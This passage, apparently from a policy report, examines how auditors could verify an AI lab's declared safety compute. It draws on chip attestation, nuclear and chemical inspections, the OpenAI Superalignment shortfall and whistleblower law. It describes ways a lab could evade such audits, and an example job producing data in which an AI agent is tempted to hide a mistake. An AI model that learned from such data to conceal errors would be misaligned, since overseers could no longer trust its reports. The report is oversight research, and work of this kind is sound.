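| On-chip mechanisms | Potentially any property of a computation | New hardware | Early designs | Only through the declared code and data |

### One inference job, attested and re-run

Suppose the invented lab declares that it used 2 million H100-equivalent hours in June to have a model write conversations in which an AI agent is tempted to hide a mistake, and reports the job as safety research. The job ran as 100,000 batches of about 20 H100-equivalent hours each.

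1. The lab gives the auditor hashes of the model, the program, and every batch's inputs and outputs.
2. The auditor collects attestations from the chips and checks that the signatures are genuine and that the hashes of the model and program match the declared ones.
3. The auditor picks 300 batches at random and re-runs them, which takes 6,000 chip-hours, or 0.3 percent of the job. If every output matches, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of the batches were false.
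4. The auditor also measures how much compute each batch needed. If the average is 20 chip-hours and a typical batch differs from it by a quarter, the job's total is 2 million hours to within about 3 percent.

The auditor now has strong evidence of the code, the model and the amount. As with the honesty run, none of it shows whether an alignment team or a product team wanted the conversations. The hashes, signatures and re-runs would be identical if the purpose were to teach a model to conceal mistakes better.

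### Where this helps with purpose

Technical evidence can still make a human judgment about purpose more reliable by showing that the code an auditor reads is the code that ran. Without it, a lab could show the auditor an alignment script and run something else. In the example, the auditor could read the instructions for writing the conversations in the program whose hash was attested, and see whether the lab planned to measure concealment or only to collect training data.

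Hashes also make it harder to hide a later use of the data. If the lab trained a new coding model in November on June's conversations, the record of the training run should list their hash. If the lab rewrote the conversations first, their hash would change, but the record of the rewriting job should list the old hash as an input and the new one as an output. The connection would be lost only if the lab did the rewriting on chips outside the scheme or somebody left the link out of the records.

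Some limits don't depend much on the purpose of the compute. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, mention a rule requiring labs to use 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for R&D. The invented lab would have to spend 576 million of its 720 million hours a month on customers, up from 216 million now. Using sealed traffic records, customer accounts and re-runs of a sample of answers, an auditor could test whether it did. If so, at most 144 million hours would remain for everything else, however the lab labelled them.

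Such a limit also reduces the damage from a false safety share. If the lab claimed to spend 36 million of those hours on safety but spent them on capabilities, its capability research would use 144 million hours instead of 108 million. That increase of a third would be a serious but bounded violation. The auditor would still have to watch for customers secretly producing training data for the lab.

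A lab could make its safety compute easier to check by giving it separate machines. The invented lab's 25.9 million hours of safety research would keep about 36,000 H100s busy all month. An auditor could count those machines, meter their power, and require attestations for every program run on them. Somebody would still have to read the programs, and the lab could no longer lend idle chips to customers when demand rose.

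### Secrets, attacks, costs and missing chips

Some of these checks could leak the information they are supposed to protect. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable for cloud companies to routinely read customers' code and data as a check. A power probe could also be used for spying, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that recovered a model's structure and weights from chips' physical signals. Their own classifier worked almost as well with only one in every 256 measurements, so a much slower probe that reveals less might be enough. Re-running is more intrusive, because the machines need the model and the original prompts. Those machines would have to be isolated, and both the lab and the verifier would have to trust the isolation.

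Signed evidence can be trusted only if the secret keys and hardware behind it are secure. A manufacturer that kept copies of its chips' keys could forge attestations, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the main security problems for on-chip checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that today's confidential computing can withstand every state-level attacker. A regulator checking a domestic lab faces a weaker opponent than a state. To forge a signature, the lab would probably need help from its chip supplier or a serious break-in, and either would leave more people able to expose the forgery.

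Probes have to be on the chips they monitor, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator to need continuous monitoring on site. Fitting probes to only a few thousand of the invented lab's million chips would save money, but the lab could run its hidden work on the others. The auditor might fit cheap dummy probes to the rest, so that the lab's staff could not tell which chips were being monitored.

None of this works on chips that the scheme leaves out. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate them. If 5 percent of the invented lab's compute were on such chips, they would provide 36 million hours a month, more than all its safety research uses. A regulator could put the burden of proof on the lab here too, which would give the lab a reason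 to replace its old machines, but this would work only for chips the regulator knew about.

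## Learning from export end-use checks and inspections of dual-use plants

Long before AI, governments had to check what dual-use goods were being used for. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and an ingredient of some inks can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. The United States inspects foreign buyers of its sensitive exports, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit chemical factories. In each case, someone declares a peaceful use and an official visits to check whether the declaration is true.

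### Visiting the buyer of an American export

Exporters of American goods with both civilian and military uses often need a licence that names the buyer and the use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sends officers abroad for end-use checks, which are visits to these buyers. A check before shipment tests whether the buyer is genuine, and a check afterwards tests whether the goods are where they should be. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), by the department's internal watchdog, describes the procedure:

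1. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for a risky shipment.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government or the company, and an officer arranges a visit.
3. The officer goes to the site, accounts for the goods, and checks that the buyer is using them as the licence allows. The officer may bring the licence conditions, an invoice, the airway bill and pictures of the product.
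4. The officer writes a report and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means full compliance, and "unfavourable" means signs of a violation, such as goods diverted to somebody else. "Unverified" means that the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused or had no office at the address.
5. A supervisor decides the final rating. After a bad one, the specialist should put the buyer on a watch list or open an investigation.

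End-use checks work best for confirming location. An officer can see a server in a rack but would need its logs to learn what it has computed. Even the location is certain only for the day of the visit. US prosecutors have accused three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. A check on such a company a week before the servers left could have found them all in place.

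### How many checks, and how good

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the latest, counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment. Its enforcement summary does not give the share of unfavourable results. The fiscal 2023 report has more detail on outcomes. The bureau completed 1,509 checks that year, and a quarter led to follow-up such as a refused licence or an investigation.

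According to the inspector general, 80 percent of the 676 checks connected with Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023 were favourable, 6 percent were unfavourable and 14 percent were unverified. Officers were more than twice as likely to leave without an answer as to find signs of a violation.

The State Department's separate programme for military exports, Blue Lantern, rated 27 percent of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 unfavourable, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The most common reason, in 55 cases, was a refusal to cooperate. The Commerce Department would have rated those cases unverified, so the two agencies' unfavourable rates measure different things. Neither rate measures how often buyers in general break the rules, because both agencies pick risky cases. HMRC likewise did not know how often tax claims in general broke the rules until it inspected some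 at random.

Few people do this work. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 the Commerce Department had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad. Axios (2025) reported that in June 2025 the bureau's head asked Congress for money to go from 12 officers to 30. Officers carried out about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025. If there were still 12 of them, each did around 135, or more than one every two working days. According to Mondaq, the budget request for fiscal 2027 includes 40 officer positions abroad.

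The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong over five years for 9.3 million exports, or about one for every 14,600 exports. In its reply to the Russia audit, the bureau objected to this kind of comparison because most American exports, such as farm goods, fall outside its authority or pose little risk. The objection is fair, and a regulator of five AI labs would have a far easier job because it could visit each one every month.

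The more useful warning for a compute audit is that records of end-use checks were poor. When the inspector general examined 157 of the Russia and Belarus checks, 111 lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit in the official database. For seven, nobody could find any supporting document, even the officer's report. Supervisors sometimes decided ratings without seeing the photographs or invoices. In the China review, 99 of the 642 checks were still open in the database, some after years. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and the bureau's managers learned this from the auditors.

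One export specialist searched shipments from the past 12 months and another went back five years, and neither kept a record that would let anyone judge whether the choice was sensible. If compute auditors worked this way, a regulator could have an auditor-approved figure for the share of compute spent on safety but no way to find out why a disputed job had counted as safety research. Auditors should record how they picked each job, with enough detail in the file for someone outside the original team to repeat its classification.

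### What refusal costs

The Chinese government allowed no US end-use checks for more than two years before October 2022, an American official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then changed its rules. If a foreign government keeps blocking a check, the company goes on the Unverified List, which brings extra restrictions. If the check still hasn't happened 60 days later, the company can go on the Entity List, which largely cuts it off from American technology. In the following year, BIS completed more than 130 checks in China.

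The threat worked because refusing would hurt companies that had nothing to hide. But the bureau did not always carry it out. It put the company on its Unverified List after only 8 of the 94 unverified checks in the Russia review. In 15 cases it did not add the company to its internal watch list either, and in 23 it did so more than a year late. Officials blamed a heavy workload.

Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to treat a refusal under an AI agreement: presume that it hides a violation, or make the refusal itself a violation. The second is simpler to enforce against a lab, because a regulator need not prove what was in the records. The deadline would have to be much shorter than 60 days, because in that time the invented lab has 1.44 billion H100-equivalent hours, enough for about 40 training runs at California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

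### Accounting for nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb, in time for other countries to react. It sets that quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For separated plutonium, it aims to detect diversion within about a month.

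Before a plant starts work, its operator gives the IAEA design information, such as the layout and the route that material takes through the building. Inspectors compare the building with the plans and decide where to measure and where to put seals and cameras. At the end of each accounting period they calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

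A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 60 and ends with 88 has 2 kilograms unaccounted for. The cause could be theft, residue in the pipes or a slightly inaccurate scale. A plant that handles 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore also relies on the seals and cameras.

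Enrichment plants are the closest nuclear equivalent of AI data centres, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material, just as the same chips can be used for safety or capabilities work. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons use around 90 percent. Inspectors can ask without warning to enter the centrifuge halls, and operators usually have about two hours to let them in. The inspectors look for changes to the pipework and take samples. They follow an agreed route because the centrifuge designs are valuable secrets. The enrichment level of the uranium is strong evidence of a plant's purpose, since a plant declared to be making reactor fuel has no reason to contain uranium at 90 percent.

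### Undeclared work in Iraq and North Korea

Baker and colleagues explain that the IAEA distinguishes between a declaration that is correct and one that is complete. In Iraq in the 1980s, for example, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment for a weapon in other buildings on the site that routine inspections did not cover. The agency learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

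In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that about 140 countries have since brought into force. These countries declare more about their nuclear programs, including every building on a nuclear site, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of nuclear material.

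Inspectors caught North Korea making a false declaration in 1992, when it said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Separated plutonium accumulates americium-241 as it ages, so chemists can work out when it was last purified. The samples indicated several operations over a few years, and the waste did not match the plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors could not establish how much plutonium was missing.

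Both problems could arise when auditing a lab's safety share. An auditor who checked only the invented lab's declared clusters could confirm all 720 million hours and still miss an undeclared building next door, as happened at Tuwaitha. Even after finding the false entry, the auditor might be unable to measure the real amount if the lab then refused further access.

### Judging chemicals by purpose and quantity

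A compute regulator could study how the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon. Under its general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The criterion covers poisons invented after governments signed the treaty, and the condition about quantity gives inspectors something to measure.

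Countries must declare, for example, any plant that makes, processes or uses more than a tonne a year of thiodiglycol, the ink ingredient. Plants above 10 tonnes can expect inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The inspectors give the country at least 48 hours' notice, stay for up to four days, and compare stocks and equipment with production records. They can also take samples and question staff, with a government representative present. If the plant bought 40 tonnes and sold ink that needed 15, it has to explain the other 25. The organisation carried out about 240 industry inspections a year before the Covid pandemic.

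The organisation has also verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, finishing in 2023. But some stocks may not have been declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017, and in 2018 a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility. If Britain is right, Russia's declaration was incomplete in the same way as Iraq's.

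### An inspection that no country requests

The convention's stronger tool for suspected cheating is the challenge inspection. Any member can request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused country cannot refuse, although the organisation's executive council can stop an abusive request by a three-quarters vote. No country had requested a challenge inspection by 2025. A government that asks for one may have to reveal its intelligence, faces embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and can expect a request in return. Governments have preferred to ask questions privately or use the narrower missions that investigated chemical attacks in Syria.

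A regulator that could inspect a lab only after a formal accusation might hesitate to make one, especially if it depended on that lab for technical advice. Random visits avoid this problem because they require no accusation. The regulator could set the number of visits each year and draw the dates by lot.

The procedure for challenge inspections is still worth copying because it protects secrets. Under "managed access", the inspected country can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. It can also limit inspectors to a share of the rooms, which they pick at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in some other way that what it has hidden is innocent. A lab could similarly hide the architecture of its next model and let an auditor choose 20 of its 200 project folders to read in full.

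The timetable would be too slow for inspecting a lab. A country can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive to let them into the site. Chemical traces often survive a hurried clean-up, and inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site while they wait. A lab could delete a month of logs in that time, so an auditor would need sealed copies or hashes of the records made before the visit.

### A ban without inspectors

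The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar rule about purpose. It bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that protective or other peaceful work cannot justify, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for looking after the treaty, began a huge secret expansion of its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed. Much of the expansion took place inside a civilian drug and vaccine organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the plant. Russia acknowledged the real cause in 1992.

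American and British experts visited four Soviet Biopreparat sites in 1991, by agreement. They doubted the civilian explanations, but their hosts had one for nearly everything, because vaccine developers also grow dangerous germs and need high-security laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. AI labs make much the same arguments about audits.

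Inspectors with stronger powers did better in Iraq. UN teams learned that in 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraq said it was for diagnosing patients, but its hospitals used at most a few hundred kilograms a year, and about 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995, after months of questions, Iraq admitted that it had produced germs for a weapons programme. The quantity exposed the programme, because a few kilograms of medium could have been for either purpose.

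### Plutonium and chip-hours

Harack and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than the data and algorithms that also go into AI, because chips are physical. Baker and colleagues add that high-end AI chips have few other uses and need large sites. In these respects they resemble centrifuges. The work that the chips do, however, behaves quite differently from nuclear material:

| | Nuclear material | Chip-hours |
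|---|---|---|
| After use | The material or its decay products remain, and chemists can measure them years later | Nothing physical remains, only logs, bills and results |
| Saving up | A country can store it for decades | Nobody can save an unused hour, but a lab can store data and models |
| Upper limit | What the country has mined, bought or made | Installed chips multiplied by time |
| Evidence of purpose | Enrichment, chemical form and location | Code, data and later use of the results |

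North Korea's plutonium contained evidence of its history, but chips keep no such record. If a lab used 10,000 chips for an undeclared job in June and deleted the records, an inspector who examined the chips in December would find no trace of the job. The trained model would be some evidence, but it fits on a few disks, and anybody with access can copy or erase it. In this respect a model is more like a germ culture than plutonium, because one small copy is enough to make more.

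The limit on chips' capacity partly makes up for this. A plutonium inspector has to worry about material that a country hid 20 years ago, whereas a chip can provide at most 24 hours of work a day. Once an auditor has found all the chips, they can balance the compute accounts every month, and any undeclared work has to use chip time that the lab reported as something else.

A regulator could also define a significant quantity for compute, such as a training run of 10^26 operations, or about 35 million H100 hours. That would be 5 percent of the invented lab's hours in one month but only 0.4 percent of its hours in a year. With a ledger accurate to 1 percent, a monthly check would reveal a missing run done entirely in June, but an annual check could miss it.

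The lab could instead take 2.9 million hours a month for a year, which nuclear inspectors would call a protracted diversion. Each monthly gap would be well within the error of 7.2 million hours. If the errors were independent from month to month, their typical total over 12 months would be about 25 million hours (7.2 × √12). The missing 35 million hours would then be suspicious but not proof of diversion. An error that always ran in the same direction, such as a wrong conversion ratio, could hide the diversion completely.

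The regulator would need a smaller unit to check a safety share. One percentage point of the invented lab's R&D compute is 4.3 million hours a month. Even then, the regulator could not tell from the ledger whether a label had been changed.

### Evidence of purpose that an auditor could use

Inspectors in all these regimes check whether a site fits its declared purpose. If a lab declared that a cluster was for serving customers, the cluster's traffic should rise and fall with the time of day, and an auditor would want to know why it had the fast internal network that training needs. An interpretability team should likewise have the right tools, staff who know how to use them, and findings that someone else in the lab has read.

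The chemical convention's quantity test is probably the best idea to borrow. Suppose a lab uses 2 million hours of compute to generate conversations for a study of concealment, but the researchers read only a tenth of them. The rest are a surplus, like Iraq's growth medium. They may be waste or spares for a later experiment, but the lab should be able to show where they are and what has used them since. A regulator could also compare similar projects and ask for an explanation when one team needs ten times as much compute as another for the same kind of question.

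Unannounced visits help because a false purpose takes work to maintain. An auditor who arrives without notice can ask to see the job a safety team is running, its latest results and its plan for next week. A team that does little real safety work may struggle to produce all three at once. The American officers who carry out export end-use checks usually lack this advantage, because the company or its government knows they are coming.

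Records and interviews are most useful together. An inspector can ask an engineer what a job was for, then check the answer against the message approving it. Baker and colleagues expect interviews to reveal violations mainly through inconsistencies, and recommend a focused investigation of the people or sites concerned when a finding is ambiguous. At an AI lab, that could mean examining every job one team ran in a quarter instead of a sample. If doubt remained, the auditor could ask for more intrusive access, such as reading code the lab had kept private.

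These tests all work when the forbidden purpose needs something the declared purpose does not, such as uranium at 90 percent or 17 extra tonnes of growth medium. They would catch a lab that invented a safety project or made one look much larger than it was. But the honesty run would pass all of them whether the lab labelled it safety or capabilities.

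## Hearing from employees

Inspectors at nuclear and chemical plants interview staff as well as measure stocks. At AI labs, staff have already revealed more about safety compute than any published audit. The best-known finding, that OpenAI's Superalignment team got far less compute than the company had seemed to promise in July 2023, came from people who knew the team.

### How the shortfall became known

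Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. On 17 May Leike posted on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He gave no figure. OpenAI told the remaining members of the roughly 25-person team that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs.

Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a report for Fortune, supplied much of the missing detail from about six unnamed sources. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's budget never came close to 20 percent of what the company had secured by July 2023. Between budgets, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati,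 the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of chips stopped the team's more ambitious projects.

The team received far less than the promised fifth of compute, but the sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to get chips for it. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, OpenAI may have meant to keep its promise until the power struggle got in the way, but if the other source is right, the company may never have budgeted for it.

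William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, later supported part of this account under his own name. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told a Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". He gave no figure either, but his statement carries more weight than an anonymous one because lying to Congress can be a crime.

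In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered the same day. According to Tech Brew, the investigation found that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not say whether that is a share of the 2023 fleet or of OpenAI's larger, later fleet. Either way, OpenAI probably fell short of its pledge as most people understood it. If the fleet had doubled by May 2024, 2 percent of it would equal 4 percent of the 2023 fleet, still short of even 5 percent a year. An hour on an old chip also usually yields less research than an hour on a new one.

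### What OpenAI said

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike on X and promised rigorous testing of new models.

On 22 July 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute it was giving to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company continued to uphold the pledge and that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He gave no percentage. The next day Altman also described the pledge as company-wide on X, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*.

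On OpenAI's reading, the company could have kept its word even if everything the sources said about the team was true. But OpenAI could easily have settled the argument in its letter. It knew how much compute its safety work had received, five senators had asked, and a figure near 5 percent would have helped its case.

Tech Brew does not mention a reply from OpenAI to the 1 to 2 percent figure. When The New Yorker asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing."

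### How strong the evidence is

Several people agreed on the main point despite the risk of speaking. Fortune's sources feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. But some may have been angry that OpenAI closed the team. They may also have learned OpenAI's total from the same person, which would make six accounts of the percentage little stronger evidence than one. The New Yorker's sources could overlap with Fortune's.

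None of the sources has published a budget sheet. The team's quarterly budgets and a list of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 would have been enough to calculate the team's share. People could still have disputed the result, because one source told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent.

An error in a source's estimate of OpenAI's total compute matters less because the team's share was so far below a fifth. If a source believed that the team had 2 percent but was wrong about the total by a factor of two, the true share would be 1 or 4 percent, still far less than a fifth. An error of that size would make the same source useless for checking Anthropic's 6 percent, because the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 12 percent.

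Testimony, or press reports of it, can also get dates wrong. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports her saying that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both her team and Superalignment. Kahn had reported the closure of Superalignment in May 2024. An error of that size, whether Campbell's or the newspaper's, could misdate a compute shortfall by two quarters.

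So it is reasonable to believe that the Superalignment team got a small fraction of the promised amount and that leaders repeatedly refused it chips. The sources were much less able to say how much compute all of OpenAI's safety work received. Their account also came too late to help the team, about three quarterly budgets after the pledge. An outsider who had asked the right questions after the first budget could have learned of the problem in 2023.

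### Who inside a lab can see the split

A researcher knows which jobs she ran, how long they waited and which chips they used. A team leader also knows the team's budget and which requests the company refused. Neither necessarily knows the company's total compute, and a safety researcher may have no idea how much the pre-training team uses.

The engineers who run the clusters can see most of the jobs but may not know what they are for. Finance staff see the bills, which don't show what the compute was used for. The executives who set the budgets are best placed to compare teams, but they are also the people an auditor would be checking.

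Directors are not necessarily better informed than staff. Natasha McCauley, who voted to fire Altman, said in a deposition played at the Musk trial that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A director who gets a slide with one safety percentage has the same difficulty checking it as the public.

What former employees know also goes out of date. Because OpenAI reassessed budgets every quarter, someone who left in March would not know what a team received in June. As agents take over research, fewer people will know what a given cluster is doing, since one researcher might launch the agents that use a tenth of a lab's chips.

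### Exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI's exit terms gave departing staff a strong reason to keep quiet. According to Kahn, the separation agreement barred them from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the clause existed. People who refused to sign would lose shares they had already earned, and OpenAI could take back the shares of anyone who signed and then broke the agreement. Because the company's value was rising fast, a long-serving researcher's shares could be worth far more than a year's salary.

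After Vox reported the terms, Altman said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing its paperwork. In his letter to the senators, Kwon promised that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except mutual ones, in which the company also agrees not to criticise the employee.

The senators had also asked about pressure through share sales. Staff at a private company can usually sell shares only at occasional events called tender offers, so a company could let former employees keep their shares but exclude them from the sales. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not settle whether former employees could be excluded from tender offers.

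In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier labs, Saunders among them, signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop such agreements and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They also asked for protection if they went public after those routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it mostly covers illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet regulated. A broken compute pledge is a good example of this gap, since OpenAI made its promise in a blog post.

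### California's whistleblower rules

SB 53 gives employees two levels of protection, according to Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Any employee with a contract under California law can report a violation of SB 53. Only "covered" employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that kills or injures someone, according to Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, which criticises the definition as too narrow. Earlier drafts also protected contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

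A member of a dangerous-capability team would probably be covered. An interpretability researcher might not be, and an engineer who runs the clusters almost certainly would not be, even though that engineer may know the most about how the lab uses its chips.

California law protects covered employees who make disclosures to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* also forbids contracts that prevent these disclosures. It does not mention journalists or private evaluators such as METR.

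Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says that officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing, must get quarterly summaries of the reports and the company's responses. Covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages.

SB 53's protection for somebody who reported a broken compute pledge would depend mainly on where the lab made the pledge. A lab that missed a compute minimum in its frontier AI framework would be violating the law, so any employee could report it. If the pledge was only in a blog post, the employee would have to argue that the lab had made a materially false statement about managing catastrophic risk. A covered employee could argue instead that the shortfall itself created a serious danger, but that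 would be hard to show from a budget alone.

Even a protected report might stay private because, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the law exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records act.

### The EU channel

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel where people who work with a model provider can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered these reports. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and no contract can waive its protections. It protects people who go to the press only in limited cases, such as when they have already reported to the authorities and nobody has acted in time.

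The channel probably would not cover a broken blog-post pledge, because the AI Act does not require a lab to keep such promises. A complaint that a lab had given its evaluation team too little compute would be much stronger, since the Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and signatories to the Code of Practice have promised evaluation teams adequate compute. An alignment team's complaint would have to rely on the vaguer commitment to allocate appropriate resources to managing risk.

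The EU directive may also do little for an engineer whom a lab dismisses in San Francisco, because member states enforce it through their own laws.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a jury if the department did not decide it within 180 days. Remedies would include getting the job back and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive them.

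Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill, which has six cosponsors from both parties. Twenty-two organisations have endorsed it, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But in June 2026, *S. 1792*, a page on the bill-tracking site Legisletter, still showed its latest action as the referral to a Senate committee in May 2025. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

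The bill covers reports of an "AI violation", defined as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Breaking a compute pledge would not by itself meet either part of the definition. It might count if the lab had misled investors about the pledge, since that could break federal securities law. A lab that broke the promise in its SB 53 framework would have broken state law, but the first part of the definition covers only federal law.

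| | Who is protected | Promise only in a blog post | Promise in an SB 53 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees under California contracts; more protection for some safety staff | Only if the lab's statement was materially false, or the shortfall was a serious danger | Yes |
| EU channel and directive | Staff, contractors and former staff, through national laws | Probably not | Only if the shortfall also breached the AI Act |
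| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Staff, contractors and former staff in the United States | Only if it broke federal law or ignored a specific danger | The same test as for a blog post |

A post on X and conversations with a reporter exposed the Superalignment shortfall, and neither American text would have covered them. A researcher who explained a compute job to an embedded evaluator might also be unprotected, unless the evaluator was working for a government investigation. Contact with METR was at issue in OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, so a lab's staff would have good reason to ask whether they were protected before they talked.

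### Making interviews routine

A whistleblower has to decide alone to come forward. In a routine interview the auditor makes the first move, and a person who agrees to one is only doing what many colleagues have done. Anthropic has said that its embedded evaluators will be able to speak directly to staff, so the access may soon exist at one lab. An auditor could use it like this:

1. After each quarterly budget, the lab gives the auditor a full staff list, including people who left during the quarter.
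2. The auditor interviews every executive who sets compute budgets and draws the other names at random from safety teams, capability teams, cluster engineers and finance. With a team as small as Superalignment, it would be simplest to talk to everyone.
3. The interviews take place without managers or company lawyers. The lab agrees in writing that no confidentiality agreement applies to them.
4. The auditor asks about facts before showing anyone the ledger, then compares the answers with it.
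5. The auditor reports the findings by group, so that the lab can't tell who said what.

Auditors should ask employees questions they can answer from memory. They could ask how much compute a person's team requested this quarter, how much it got, and on which chips. They could also ask what the person ran last month, who wanted the result, and whether anyone has asked them to change a project's name or category. A question such as "does this company take safety seriously?" would produce opinions that an auditor can't compare with anything.

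Suppose the invented lab has 500 research staff, 20 of them know it is deliberately relabelling capability work, and an auditor interviews 40 people at random each quarter. There is an 82 percent chance that the 40 include at least one of the 20. If only 5 of the 20 would admit it, the chance of interviewing at least one of those 5 is 34 percent in one quarter and 81 percent over four. A scheme known only to three executives would be much harder to find this way, since all three would be interviewed and have reason to lie.

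### Are witnesses and penalties enough?

The AI Futures Project suggests that harsh penalties, whistleblower interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough for the compute that serves customers. Even there, it would prefer to have auditors inside the lab.

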